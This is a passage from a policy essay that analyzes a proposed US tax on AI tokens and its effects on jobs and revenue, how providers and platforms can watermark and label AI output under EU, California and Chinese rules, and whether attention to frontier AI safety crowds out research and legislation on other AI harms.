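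The 2% and 3% rates apply while U-4, a measure of unemployment, is at or below 5%, and they rise when it goes higher. U-4 counts people who are looking for work and people who have stopped looking because they think there are no jobs for them. It may be a poor signal of job losses from AI, since hiring of young workers in occupations exposed to AI has fallen while unemployment has hardly moved. An ordinary recession would also raise the tax, even if AI did not contribute to it. The Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency.

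All the money would go to a new Work Protection Administration in the Labor Department, modeled on the New Deal program that employed millions of Americans in the 1930s. It would give grants to states, cities, tribes, schools and nonprofits to hire people for work such as child care, housing and infrastructure. The jobs would have to be full-time, with health coverage and at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave, and a person would have to do the main duties. Up to 20% of the fund each year could pay for training.

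The bill would also authorize $20 million a year for the Bureau of Labor Statistics to study AI's effects on work, including lower pay and shorter hours. That research would be useful with or without the tax. As with the data-center moratorium, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill when the new Congress begins in January.

### What the tax would add to the price

In the earlier debugging example, an hour of work costs $50 from a software engineer and between $1 and $10 from AI. A 2% tax adds between 2 and 20 cents to the AI's price, if the provider passes all of it on to the customer. To make AI as expensive as the engineer, the rate would have to be much higher:

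($50 − $10) ÷ $10 = 400%

($50 − $1) ÷ $1 = 4,900%

The 3% rate would add 3 to 30 cents. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, says his company would be willing to pay 10%, but even that would add at most a dollar. A tax at rates like these could raise money, but it could not save the engineer's job.

It could still affect an employer for whom the choice was very close. A 2% tax makes AI more expensive than a $50 engineer only if the AI already costs more than $49.02. Early AI systems for a new kind of work may cost that much, but their prices tend to fall, so the tax would mostly delay the moment when AI becomes cheaper. If the price of a given piece of AI work fell by a factor of three each year, the delay would be:

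years = ln(1 + tax rate) ÷ ln(3)

| Tax rate | Delay |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1 week |
| 10% | 1 month |
| 400% | 18 months |
| 4,900% | 3 years and 7 months |

A one-week delay makes no difference to anyone's career. An eighteen-month delay might help a programmer retrain, but it would require a 400% tax, and no one in Congress has proposed anything close to that.

During a shortage, a small tax on inference might not raise its price. When every chip is busy and customers are already bidding against each other, a provider can't easily charge 2% more without losing some of them, so it would pay much of the tax out of its profits. That may suit people who want AI companies to contribute more, but employers would have the same reason to replace workers as before.

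Casar does want to give employers less reason to automate. He wrote in The American Prospect that an AI tax should slow job losses as well as pay for a jobs program, and he told the Times that the country should remove incentives to automate jobs. His office says the bill would help cancel out a tax break for companies that automate. As OnLabor explains the argument, employers pay payroll tax on their workers but can typically write off what they spend on AI. Employers can deduct wages too, so the difference comes from the payroll tax. An employer owes about 7.65% on most wages, or $3.83 on the engineer's $50, compared with a 20-cent tax on $10 of AI work. The bill's starting rates would therefore offset part of the difference in tax rates but very little of the difference in price.

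### How much money it would raise

Casar argues that revenue from an AI tax would grow if AI use drove layoffs, even before AI companies showed a profit (Common Dreams' *Progressives Demand AI Tax to Prevent 'Great Depression Levels of Unemployment'*). This is an advantage over raising the corporate income tax. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are unprofitable, according to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a Vanderbilt University paper.

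Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $30 billion by the end of March 2026. A 3% tax on that would raise $900 million a year. If a public job cost $75,000 a year in pay, benefits and administration, the tax would fund 12,000 jobs. Employing the 850,000 extra unemployed people implied by Goldman Sachs's forecast would cost about $64 billion a year. A 3% tax would raise that much only if AI companies had $2.1 trillion in taxable revenue. The tax rate would rise with unemployment, but it would have to rise far above 3% to fund that many jobs from much lower revenue.

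Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University quoted by Rep. Greg Casar's office, says the tax will raise little revenue if AI doesn't replace millions of workers. But companies would also pay it on AI that helps people do their jobs, so it could raise a lot of money in a year with no job losses. And when AI does replace someone, the tax could raise very little, because AI is so much cheaper than a worker.

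The firms that relied most on freelancers spent only 3 cents more on AI for each dollar they cut from freelance spending. If AI replaced $1 million of freelance work at that rate, a 3% tax on the $30,000 of new AI spending would raise $900. Similarly, when $10 of AI work replaces $50 of the engineer's wages, the government loses $7.65 in employer and worker payroll taxes, plus income tax, and a 2% tax on the AI work recovers 20 cents. The government gets most of the payroll tax back if the engineer finds another job, but if many people don't, an AI tax at these rates can't replace the lost revenue. About three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from labor.

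Falling prices would reduce the revenue further, because H.R. 10044 and *Position*, the token-tax paper, both propose taxing a percentage of what the provider bills. If a developer halves its price when its costs halve, the tax on generating a website also halves, even though the web designer whom the AI replaced is still out of work. *Position* argues that a token tax is more stable than a tax on FLOP, because generating the same website with half the computation would halve the FLOP tax but leave the number of tokens unchanged. That argument holds for a fixed charge per token, but not for a percentage of a bill that falls with costs.

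### Should businesses pay it?

Economists who favor token taxes often want to exempt the business use that Casar wants to discourage. In *The future of tax policy*, a Brookings article, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) expect governments to rely less on taxing work and more on taxing consumption. They think a token tax on a consumer chatbot makes sense as a kind of sales tax, but they would exempt business-to-business sales because taxes on tools and materials make production less efficient. They compare taxing AI hardware to taxing steel during the Industrial Revolution. Korinek holds an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, though the company had no role in the analysis.

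One concern is that a tax can apply several times to the same work. Suppose an AI company sells $100 of tokens to a software firm, which uses them in a $300 service for accountants. If both sales count as AI services, a 3% tax collects $3 on the first and $9 on the second, so the original $100 is taxed twice. A company that built both the model and the service might pay only once, which would favor large companies.

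Exempting business use from a token tax would leave untaxed almost every case in which AI takes somebody's job. An insurer that replaced its claims staff with AI would owe nothing, while a student would pay tax on her chatbot subscription. *Position* argues that taxes on automation can remove employers' incentive to replace people, but it recommends exempting AI that one business sells to another. Its token tax might therefore raise money from consumers, but it would not discourage the insurer from replacing its staff.

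Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, complain that lawmakers started choosing a tax before deciding what it was for. Their objection applies well to a token tax, because its two main purposes, raising money and discouraging automation, conflict. A low rate raises money because employers keep automating, while a rate high enough to stop them leaves no AI use to tax for that work. Casar could reasonably want some of both, but no single rate would give him much of both for the same job.

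Gordon and Patel prefer to tax income from capital more heavily in general, according to a summary by Observatorio Global UDLAP. Such a tax would also reach an employer whose profits rose after it replaced its staff, even if it had spent little on AI. Muresianu, in *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, also opposes a special tax on AI. He recommends general consumption taxes and changes to unemployment insurance, which he considers worthwhile however AI develops. Sharfuddin (2025), in *A Proactive Response to AI-Driven Job Displacement*, would change how the tax code treats training. Businesses can deduct the cost of equipment immediately, and she argues that it should be as easy for them to invest in the workers who have to learn to use it.

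Ramzanali is more sympathetic to special taxes on AI, and Casar's office quotes him supporting its jobs program. His paper lists a token tax as one of 34 options but doesn't favor any of them. He points out that besides raising money, taxes can discourage layoffs and limit the power of large companies. Some of his other options, such as a layoff tax or a surcharge for displaced workers, would charge the employer that displaced the workers. These fit the harm better than a tax on every token, although a layoff tax would not apply to a firm that only stopped hiring.

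Some AI leaders would accept a tax close to Casar's. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that Dario Amodei has suggested a 3% federal tax on revenue from model use and that Bill Gates supports taxing tokens and robots. Senator Sanders has proposed a much larger tax, a one-time 50% levy on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give the public shares in the companies. Those shares would gain value if the companies became very profitable, even if token prices kept falling.

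### Useful work, foreign providers and local models

A tax high enough to protect jobs would also stop people from using AI where it does no harm. For example, a private clinic might pay $10 for AI to translate a week's discharge instructions, improving its patients' care by an amount worth $30. With a 2% tax, the clinic would pay $10.20 and continue. With a 400% tax, it would have to pay $50, so it would stop. Its patients would lose the translations, and the government would get no revenue. Economists call the $20 of lost net benefit a deadweight loss, and these losses generally grow faster than the tax rate.

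No one has good estimates of how large they would be. *Position* calls for simulations of how customers and AI companies would respond, and suggests starting the tax only when companies earn very large profits and exempting small firms. Lucas Irwin, one of the paper's three authors, has since begun work on a simulation of the British economy, according to INET Oxford's *Token taxes as a mechanism for reducing AI-driven power concentration*. Such a simulation would need realistic assumptions about how employers choose between workers and AI, and there is still little evidence on that.

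The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, argues that a tax on American providers would encourage American companies to buy AI from foreign ones. With a 2% tax, a company with a $1 million AI bill would save $20,000 by switching, which might not cover the cost of moving its data and testing another model. At 400%, it would save $4 million. Tax rates that could protect jobs are therefore also the most likely to drive customers abroad.

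Governments could avoid some of this by taxing AI where the customer is, as *Position* recommends. A French company would pay French tax on its tokens whether the data center was in France or Texas. Countries without AI companies of their own would also get some revenue. But the United States threatened tariffs when European countries taxed digital services this way, and a small country might drop its tax under such a threat. Korinek and Lockwood want governments to coordinate their rules so that companies neither escape the tax nor pay it twice.

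A tax is easiest to enforce when one company sells AI to another, because both have records of the sale. It is harder to enforce when a tax office has to check the number of tokens, because the provider counts them. *Position* proposes that cloud companies keep separate records, and that tax offices charge a standard amount for each type of model when they can't verify the count. It acknowledges that researchers still have to develop reliable methods for both.

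A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers has no seller to report the transaction. H.R. 10044 would tax such a company if it used the model to reduce workforce costs, according to Casar's office. This provision comes closer to targeting job losses than anything else in the bill. But a tax office would have to decide whether the model was the reason a company's payroll was smaller than it might have been, for example when an accounting firm installs an open model and then doesn't replace two payroll clerks who retire.

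## What can hosts and inference providers do for the information ecosystem?

A cap or a tax on inference would do little to protect shared knowledge, because a wrong answer or a persuasive message takes very few tokens. Companies that supply AI may be able to do more by marking their models' output so that others can recognize it, though each company's options depend on what it can see.

### What each company can see

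Suppose somebody runs a fake local news site that publishes 10,000 AI-written articles a day and posts them on social media. They could download an open-weight model and run it on rented chips, or pay another company to run a model for them. Four kinds of company might be involved: the host that offers the model for download, the cloud provider that rents out the chips, the inference provider that runs models for customers, and the social media platform.

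| Company | What it can see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud firm that rents out chips | The account, the number of chips, the hours, power use and network traffic | The prompts and the articles |
| Site that hosts model files | The files, who uploaded them and how often people download them | What anyone does with the model afterwards |
| Inference provider | The account, the prompts and the articles | Where the articles end up |
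| Consumer service, such as a social network or search engine | The articles and how many people see them | Which model wrote them, unless it runs the model or finds a mark |

A cloud firm charges by the chip-hour, so it has to measure how much each customer uses. Customers install their own software and often encrypt their data, and contracts usually forbid the firm from looking at either. A hospital, for example, would be unlikely to rent chips from a company that read its patients' records.

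Volume is also a poor sign of this kind of harm. At 1,000 tokens each, the articles come to 10 million tokens a day. With the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples, that takes:

10⁷ tokens × 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token = 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

An H100 doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second would finish the work in about an hour, or in about ten hours at a tenth of that speed. The fake news site would look to the cloud firm like any other very small customer.

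An inference provider can see much more than a company that only rents out chips. If a customer requests 10,000 stories about a town council, the provider receives the request and generates the stories. But it can't easily tell whether the customer will publish them as news or use them to test a spam filter. A social network sees the published articles but may not know that AI wrote them. Some companies have several of these roles. Google, for example, rents out chips, sells access to its models and shows AI Overviews to people who search.

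### Cloud companies as record-keepers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) proposes that governments use cloud companies as intermediaries in regulating frontier AI. In Ansari's summary, these companies would secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers do and help enforce the rules. Verification would include checking customers' identities, classifying their workloads (as training or inference, for instance) and adding up the compute they use.

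A cloud company could do most of this without reading anything a model writes. That is good for privacy, but it also means the records wouldn't help anyone find the fake news site.

Ansari, writing in September 2026, still treats the idea as a proposal. The US Commerce Department made a similar proposal in January 2024, that cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report some of their large training runs. But that plan relied partly on the executive order that President Trump later revoked. The chip export rule of November 2026 does not address what a customer's model writes.

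The same duties could in principle apply to inference, but Ansari says nobody has worked out how. A large training run is one long job for an identifiable customer, whereas an inference provider handles a huge number of small requests, many of them sent by software. Monitoring each request would also intrude much more on people's privacy. Partly for that reason, Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale AI computing from compute rules. That exclusion would also cover a fake news site that needs only one chip.

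### Signed records and watermarks

A provider can mark AI output at any volume, for example by attaching a signed record to each file. When an AI service generates an image, it records that the image came from AI and when it was made. The record also includes a hash, a short code calculated from the file. The service signs the record with a private cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check who signed it and whether the image has changed, because an altered image no longer matches the hash.

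IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, says that only one technology, C2PA, meets the criteria for signed records in the EU's code on AI-generated content. A valid C2PA record shows where a file came from, but not that its contents are true. Somebody could attach a valid record to a real photograph and publish it with a false caption.

These records are metadata, which is information stored alongside the content. People can lose them by accident when they copy, reformat or re-upload a file, as Mondaq's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* points out. A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the content. In an image, it might be a pattern of tiny pixel changes that software can detect but people don't notice.

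Plain text can't carry metadata, and its watermark has to be in the choice of words. In one simple method, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into two halves at every step, and the model slightly favors one half. The text still reads normally. A detector with the key counts how many tokens came from the favored half. In 200 tokens of human writing, it should find about 100, with a standard deviation of about 7. If the model picks from the favored half 65% of the time, the detector should find about 130:

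(130 − 100) ÷ 7.1 ≈ 4.2 standard deviations

Fewer than one in 50,000 human-written texts would reach that count by chance. Short texts are much harder to identify reliably. With only 50 tokens, the detector would find 32 or 33 instead of the 25 expected by chance, and roughly one human-written text in 50 would score that high too.

### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026 and has no threshold for training compute or number of users. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, companies that provide AI systems must tell people when they are interacting with AI and put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. Organizations that use the systems ("deployers") must label deepfakes. They must also label AI-written text on matters of public interest,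 unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

The July amendments delayed only part of this. Companies whose systems were on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to start marking their output, while newer systems had to comply immediately, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Nobody has to mark content that was already circulating, though Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) adds that the Commission recommends it where feasible. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

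The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), which is separate from the code for frontier models, generally requires both a signed record and a watermark for images, audio, video and documents such as PDFs. Plain text needs only a watermark, and very short text, which can be no longer than 200 tokens, needs none.

Companies that sign the code must also offer a free detector. Those with fewer than 1 million monthly users may charge people who submit very large numbers of files, but regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers always get free access.

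About 190 organizations had signed by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the European Commission (2026). Its list of signatories doesn't include SpaceXAI or DeepSeek. Companies that haven't signed must still obey Article 50 and show the authorities that their own methods are adequate.

A detector usually recognizes only the watermarks it was built for, so a fact-checker who doesn't know where an image came from may have to try many detectors. The Commission's list has 95 signatories to the part of the code on marking. If she tried 95 detectors, and each independently gave a false alarm on one genuine image in 1,000, she would get at least one false alarm on about 9% of genuine images:

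1 − 0.999⁹⁵ ≈ 9%

Bontcheva and colleagues give signatories until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together. Signatories could, for example, build a shared detector or add a public signal to each file that shows which detector to use. Massin (2026) reports in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* that Google has partnered with other AI developers, including OpenAI and Nvidia. If more companies used the same watermark, fact-checkers would need fewer detectors.

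### The EU's gap for hosts

Hosting services fall outside Article 50. The Commission's guidelines only "strongly encourage" them to preserve marks and help people detect AI content, according to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers*.

The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that Article 50 applies to AI systems, not to general-purpose models themselves. A developer that publishes only a model's parameters may therefore have no duty to build in a watermark. The code encourages developers to do so anyway, since everyone who builds a service on the model could then use the same watermark.

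If they don't, the duty falls on whoever uses the model. The man with the fake news site would have to label his own articles, and he has the strongest reason not to. WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that works with video, asked for stronger requirements on open-weight models in its comments on the code's second draft. The final version encourages developers of these models to add watermarks but doesn't solve this problem.

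### California and China

A 2025 amendment, AB 853, delayed the start of California's SB 942 from January to 2 August 2026. Companies with more than 1 million monthly users must offer a free detector, let users add a visible label to content, and embed a hidden label that identifies the company, the system and the date. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. The law doesn't cover text, so it would not apply to the fake articles.

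AB 853 also gives hosts duties that they don't have under Article 50. From 1 January 2027, sites that offer AI systems for download may not knowingly offer one that doesn't add the required hidden labels. From the same date, large social networks, search engines and similar platforms must check for standard provenance data, show users what they find and leave the data in place. From 2028, makers of cameras and phones must ensure that new devices let people add a signed record to genuine photographs.

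China's labeling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, cover text as well as images, audio and video. AI services must add visible labels to many kinds of content and put hidden ones in the metadata of files. Social networks must check that metadata and label a post as AI-generated if the metadata identifies it as such. If the metadata is missing but the user says they used AI, the network labels the post as possibly AI-generated. It can also label a post as suspected AI content when it detects other signs. The measures set no fines themselves and rely on penalties in other Chinese laws.

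China's approach makes better use of what each company knows. The inference provider knows that AI made the content, and the metadata passes that information to the social network, which knows who is viewing the content. This still depends on the inference provider adding the metadata and on the metadata staying in the file.

### How many labels reach people

In October 2025, the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with C2PA metadata to eight social media platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description. The same month, Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported that platforms had correctly labeled only about 30% of the more than 500 AI-generated posts in its test.

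Both tests took place before Article 50 and California's law applied, so labeling may have improved since. They also measured what viewers saw, so they may have missed watermarks that survived the upload but that the platform never checked for.

The EU code requires marks to survive ordinary handling, such as compression, cropping and screenshots. Until regulators recognize a common test, companies can use their own, so a 95% survival rate at one company may not be comparable to 95% at another.

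Incomplete labeling could also mislead people about unlabeled content. Suppose 300 of every 1,000 images in a feed are AI-generated, and the platform labels 30% of those. Then 210 of the 910 unlabeled images are AI-generated, and someone who assumed that unlabeled images were genuine would be wrong 23% of the time.

More labels might not help if people stop noticing them. When Meta signed the code, it warned that a growing number of different labels could be "overwhelming people", according to PPC Land (2026). Meta has an interest in lighter rules, but it is right that labels are useful only if people can understand them.

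### What labels can and can't fix

Labels are most useful when content does harm because people don't know that AI made it. A fake video of a candidate taking a bribe is much less convincing if viewers can see where it came from. The same is true of fake product reviews and invented local news, although the people who produce them will often avoid services that add labels.

Labels help much less when an AI answer replaces a visit to the source. Google already labels its AI Overviews as AI, yet people who see them still visit fewer websites. A two-sentence answer may also be too short to need a watermark, and the publisher loses a reader whether or not the answer has one.

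A search engine could do more than a cloud firm to help websites that lose readers to AI answers, because it has data on which pages it used for an answer, how many people saw the answer and how many clicked through. A law could require it to give each publisher those figures. They wouldn't bring the readers back, but publishers could use them to negotiate payment, and researchers could see which kinds of website were losing the most readers.

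A label doesn't correct a wrong date, either, though it might prompt a careful reader to check. And some AI-written text needs no visible label. The newspaper that replaced its fact-checkers with a model could publish AI-written articles unlabeled if an editor reviewed them and the paper took responsibility. Media companies can use their existing review procedures for this, according to *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026). That protects editorial independence, but readers wouldn't learn that nobody at the paper could check a story without the model.

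Labels also don't stop people from losing skills, since a student who asks a chatbot for an essay already knows that the chatbot wrote it. For this kind of harm, watermarks may be more useful to researchers. With access to several companies' detectors, researchers could test a large sample of new web pages and estimate how much of the text came from each company's models. Repeating the test every year would help show whether a few models were producing a growing share of what people read. Developers could use the same detectors to keep AI-generated text out of their training data.

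### Privacy and free expression

A record that helps people identify a fake can also help somebody trace the person who made a genuine file. Suppose an activist uses AI to blur the faces in a video of a protest. It is useful for viewers to know that AI altered the video, but a record that included her name or location could get her arrested.

WITNESS complained that the second draft of the EU code had no privacy safeguards for signed records, and said that people disagree about what counts as personal data in them. The final version tells companies to leave out private information when they add extra details. If a user asks to include her name, or the company strictly needs it, the code encourages the company to store the name separately from the AI label. Companies must also delete files that people submit to their detectors as soon as the check is done, and may keep only minimal data such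 as traffic logs.

The code creates no general duty to log prompts. In China, a user can ask for content without a visible label, but the AI company must then keep a record of the request for at least six months. That record helps the authorities trace fraudsters and would also help them trace dissidents.

Detectors can also lead to false accusations. If a university checked 100,000 honest essays with a detector that wrongly flagged one in 1,000, it would accuse 100 students of cheating. Bontcheva and colleagues would let companies limit access to detectors for plain text to verified experts because the results may be misleading. But those experts include educational institutions, so students would still depend on their university to treat a positive result as a reason to ask questions, not as proof.

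Article 50 still requires people to disclose deepfakes in art, satire and fiction, but in a way that doesn't spoil the work. For example, a comedian could put the notice in the credits if viewers would see it soon enough to understand what they were watching.

Governments could ask inference providers to go further and refuse to write false or misleading articles. Providers would then have to judge unpublished drafts, often without knowing their purpose. They might stop a fake news site, but they might also turn away a novelist or a researcher building a test for fake news, and nobody else would know about the refusal. If providers watermarked the text instead, all three could get their text, and a social network that checked for the watermark could still tell readers that AI had written it.

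## Does attention to compute crowd out work on these risks?

Labels, outage drills and studies of job losses need money, researchers and time in legislatures. Some critics think the fear of catastrophe, and the compute thresholds it led to, have taken up too much of these resources. They often treat three claims as one: that talk of catastrophe distracts the public from other harms, that frontier safety takes funding and researchers away from structural risks, and that laws built on compute thresholds use up the political chance to regulate how people use AI. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a foundation could move all its grants to model testing while voters worried about their jobs as much as ever.

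### What would count as crowding out

Unequal shares of funding aren't enough to show crowding out. Suppose a foundation spends $10 million a year on AI, with $8 million for structural risks and $2 million for frontier safety. If a new donor gives it another $10 million for frontier safety, structural work falls from 80% of the budget to 40% but still receives $8 million. If the foundation instead moves $4 million from structural risks to frontier safety, the share also falls to 40%, but structural work loses half its funding.

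Even a new donation to frontier work could take money from research on jobs, if the donor would otherwise have funded that research. To show crowding out, critics have to establish what would have happened without the frontier work, which is much harder than counting grants.

### Headlines about extinction

According to *Big bang, low bar*, the claim that talk of AI's existential risks distracts the public from its immediate harms became prominent in 2023, when an editorial in *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online survey experiments with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons between February and June 2024.

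One group read five headlines and opening lines about existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, or how much they would matter.

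Reading about extinction raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, which participants still rated as more likely than a catastrophe. The one sign of distraction came in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result just short of statistical significance after adjustment (P = 0.051). There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment.

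The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* concludes from this study that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That is fair for the participants but goes too far for governments, because a minister with time for one bill has to choose between risks that a participant can rate equally, such as extinction and job losses both at 8 out of 10. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee warned against this kind of distraction, saying that exaggerated fears for human existence must not divert policymakers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

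The experiments may also miss some distraction among the public. A newspaper that puts extinction on its front page may leave out a story about layoffs. Comparing the extinction group with the control group can't measure this effect, because the control group saw no headlines. Gradual disempowerment also doesn't fit the study's categories, since it could begin with ordinary job losses and end in an existential catastrophe.

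Still, the risk of extinction does not seem to hold the public's attention well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested campaign messages about AI. They argue that warnings about existential risk have not led to sustained public action, and that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern more.

### Who writes the papers

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences by their titles and abstracts. The number of papers on AI safety, which they define narrowly as work on controlling and understanding highly capable systems, grew from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025. The number on AI ethics, which includes work on discrimination, privacy and misinformation, grew from 318 to 1,213.

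Silva and Oduro argue that safety has overshadowed ethics, and safety papers did overtake ethics papers in 2025. But ethics papers nearly quadrupled while total papers at the conferences nearly tripled, so ethics kept a fairly steady share of 5% to 7%. Silva and Oduro's case is somewhat stronger at the machine-learning and language conferences, where ethics fell to 4.2% of papers in 2025. Even there, the new safety researchers need not have come from ethics, since about 88% of the papers accepted across all ten conferences that year had neither subject as a main concern.

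Compute rules account for very little of the growth in safety research. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about technical governance and policy. Almost three-quarters were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training. Ethics researchers wrote little about structural risks. Of their 4,226 papers, 187 were mainly about misinformation and public discourse, and 58 were about labor, including the work of preparing data for AI. Economists publish most of their research on jobs elsewhere, so these counts understate the total.

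*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined generative AI papers published since 2020 by five AI companies and six American universities. A search of titles and abstracts found high-risk subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion in 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'. The companies had published about six papers on persuasion, flattery and similar behavior, and none on addiction or on users who form relationships with chatbots.

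Strauss and colleagues blame both ideas about existential risk and commercial motives, but commercial motives alone may explain the companies' record. If a company published evidence that its chatbot was addictive, that evidence might later be used against it in court. It would have this reason not to publish even if no government had ever set a compute threshold. University researchers, by contrast, rarely get the data they would need.

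A better test would follow individual researchers. Frontier safety would have crowded out work on bias or jobs if people left that work for frontier safety when new grants appeared and nobody replaced them. It would not have done so if the newcomers had previously worked on image recognition.

### Grants and staff

Far more people probably work on AI alignment and control than on these risks. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that about 1,000 people work on alignment and control, and only tens on many other risks. 80,000 Hours names four organizations where people might research gradual disempowerment, but its profile of the problem gives no staffing or funding figures.

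Much of the research on gradual disempowerment comes from people who already worked on AI safety. The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group led the original paper, and Anthropic employees co-wrote the study of disempowerment in conversations with Claude. If frontier safety had attracted less money, there might now be less research on disempowerment.

The history of Britain's AI Security Institute also suggests that attention to frontier models can lead to funding for work on structural risks. The government set up the institute shortly before the 2023 AI Safety Summit. In 2024 the UK government's *Systemic AI safety fast grants* said that the institute had so far focused on the models themselves, but that risks also depended on the systems and infrastructure around them. The government offered up to £8.5 million for research that included these wider risks, according to Computer Weekly's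 *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research*.

The institute then chose 20 projects from more than 300 applications and gave each up to £200,000, for a total of at most £4 million (UK AI Security Institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*). One project examines how automation affects operators' skills, another trains union workers to recognize risks from AI, and a third studies how disinformation could cause disorder during a security incident. Others are more technical, such as research on AI agents in games and telecom networks, so only part of the money went to structural risks.

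For comparison, the institute's separate fund for AI security research had a similar sum, £5 million, and the same limit per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. The institute's 2025 research agenda includes societal resilience and AI's influence on people alongside cyberattacks and autonomous systems, according to UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute sets out research roadmap*. Neither the grants nor the list of topics shows how the institute divides its own staff, and the number of people working on each topic could vary widely.

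Reviewers had shortlisted 82 of the applications for the systemic grants. Funding them all would have cost at most £16.4 million:

82 × £200,000 = £16.4 million

A lack of money therefore seems to have limited this research more than a lack of people did. A bigger budget would probably have produced more of it without taking anyone away from frontier safety.

### What states passed in 2025 and 2026

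If frontier laws made it politically harder to pass other AI laws, the states that adopted them should have passed fewer afterwards. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) gives New York University's count of state laws. The table's last row adds the three states that now have frontier laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

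| State legislation | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI laws enacted by 1 July | 121 | 109 |
| Data-center laws enacted by 1 July | 27 | 28 |
| States that had enacted an AI law by 1 July | 39 | 29 |
| Companion-chatbot laws | 2 in the full year | 14 by 1 July |
| New frontier-model laws | California, New York | Illinois |

The number of AI laws fell by about 10%, but three states' frontier laws are unlikely to explain a nationwide decline. Brennen thinks federal pressure may have discouraged some states. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws. But his order listed child safety and data centers among the subjects states should remain free to regulate, and legislators then paid particular attention to both.

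California and New York have also been among the most active regulators of how people use AI. California's frontier law and its companion-chatbot law took effect on the same day in January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). Blank Rome's *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download* (2026) describes 13 more AI laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026. One requires human involvement when an employer uses an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone, another prohibits removing digital watermarks, and a third requires employers to give detailed notice when AI displaces workers.

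In October, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a law banning chatbot features that could harm children, such as flattery and claims to be human. It takes effect on 1 January, according to the Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026), the same day as the state's frontier law. California and New York regulate many things, so their record doesn't prove that frontier laws help other AI laws pass. But it gives little reason to think that frontier laws block them.

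Frontier models also made up a small share of the AI bills legislators considered. Of the state AI bills that the Future of Privacy Forum tracked in 2025, 9.6% concerned employment, 3.8% chatbots and 2.9% frontier or foundation models (*The State of State AI 2025 SUPPLEMENTAL*, 2025). These counts give every bill equal weight, although legislators may spend more effort on one frontier bill than on 20 small ones. A deal in which legislators gave up a hiring bill to save a frontier-model bill would be much better evidence of crowding out.

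The critics are right that broad protections against algorithmic discrimination, an important kind of rule, have done badly. Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of these protections, which are among the rules that most directly address the problem of employers sharing a flawed hiring program. Colorado greatly narrowed its 2024 law in 2026. But Colorado has no frontier law, and its governor had worried about the original law's effect on innovation since signing it. Opposition to broad regulation explains the change better than competition from compute thresholds does.

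Child safety may draw more of legislators' time away from these risks than compute does. Most of the new chatbot laws deal with disclosure, self-harm and the protection of minors. They may reduce some people's emotional dependence on AI, but they would not help a hospital that can no longer schedule appointments without it.

### Bargains in Congress and the EU

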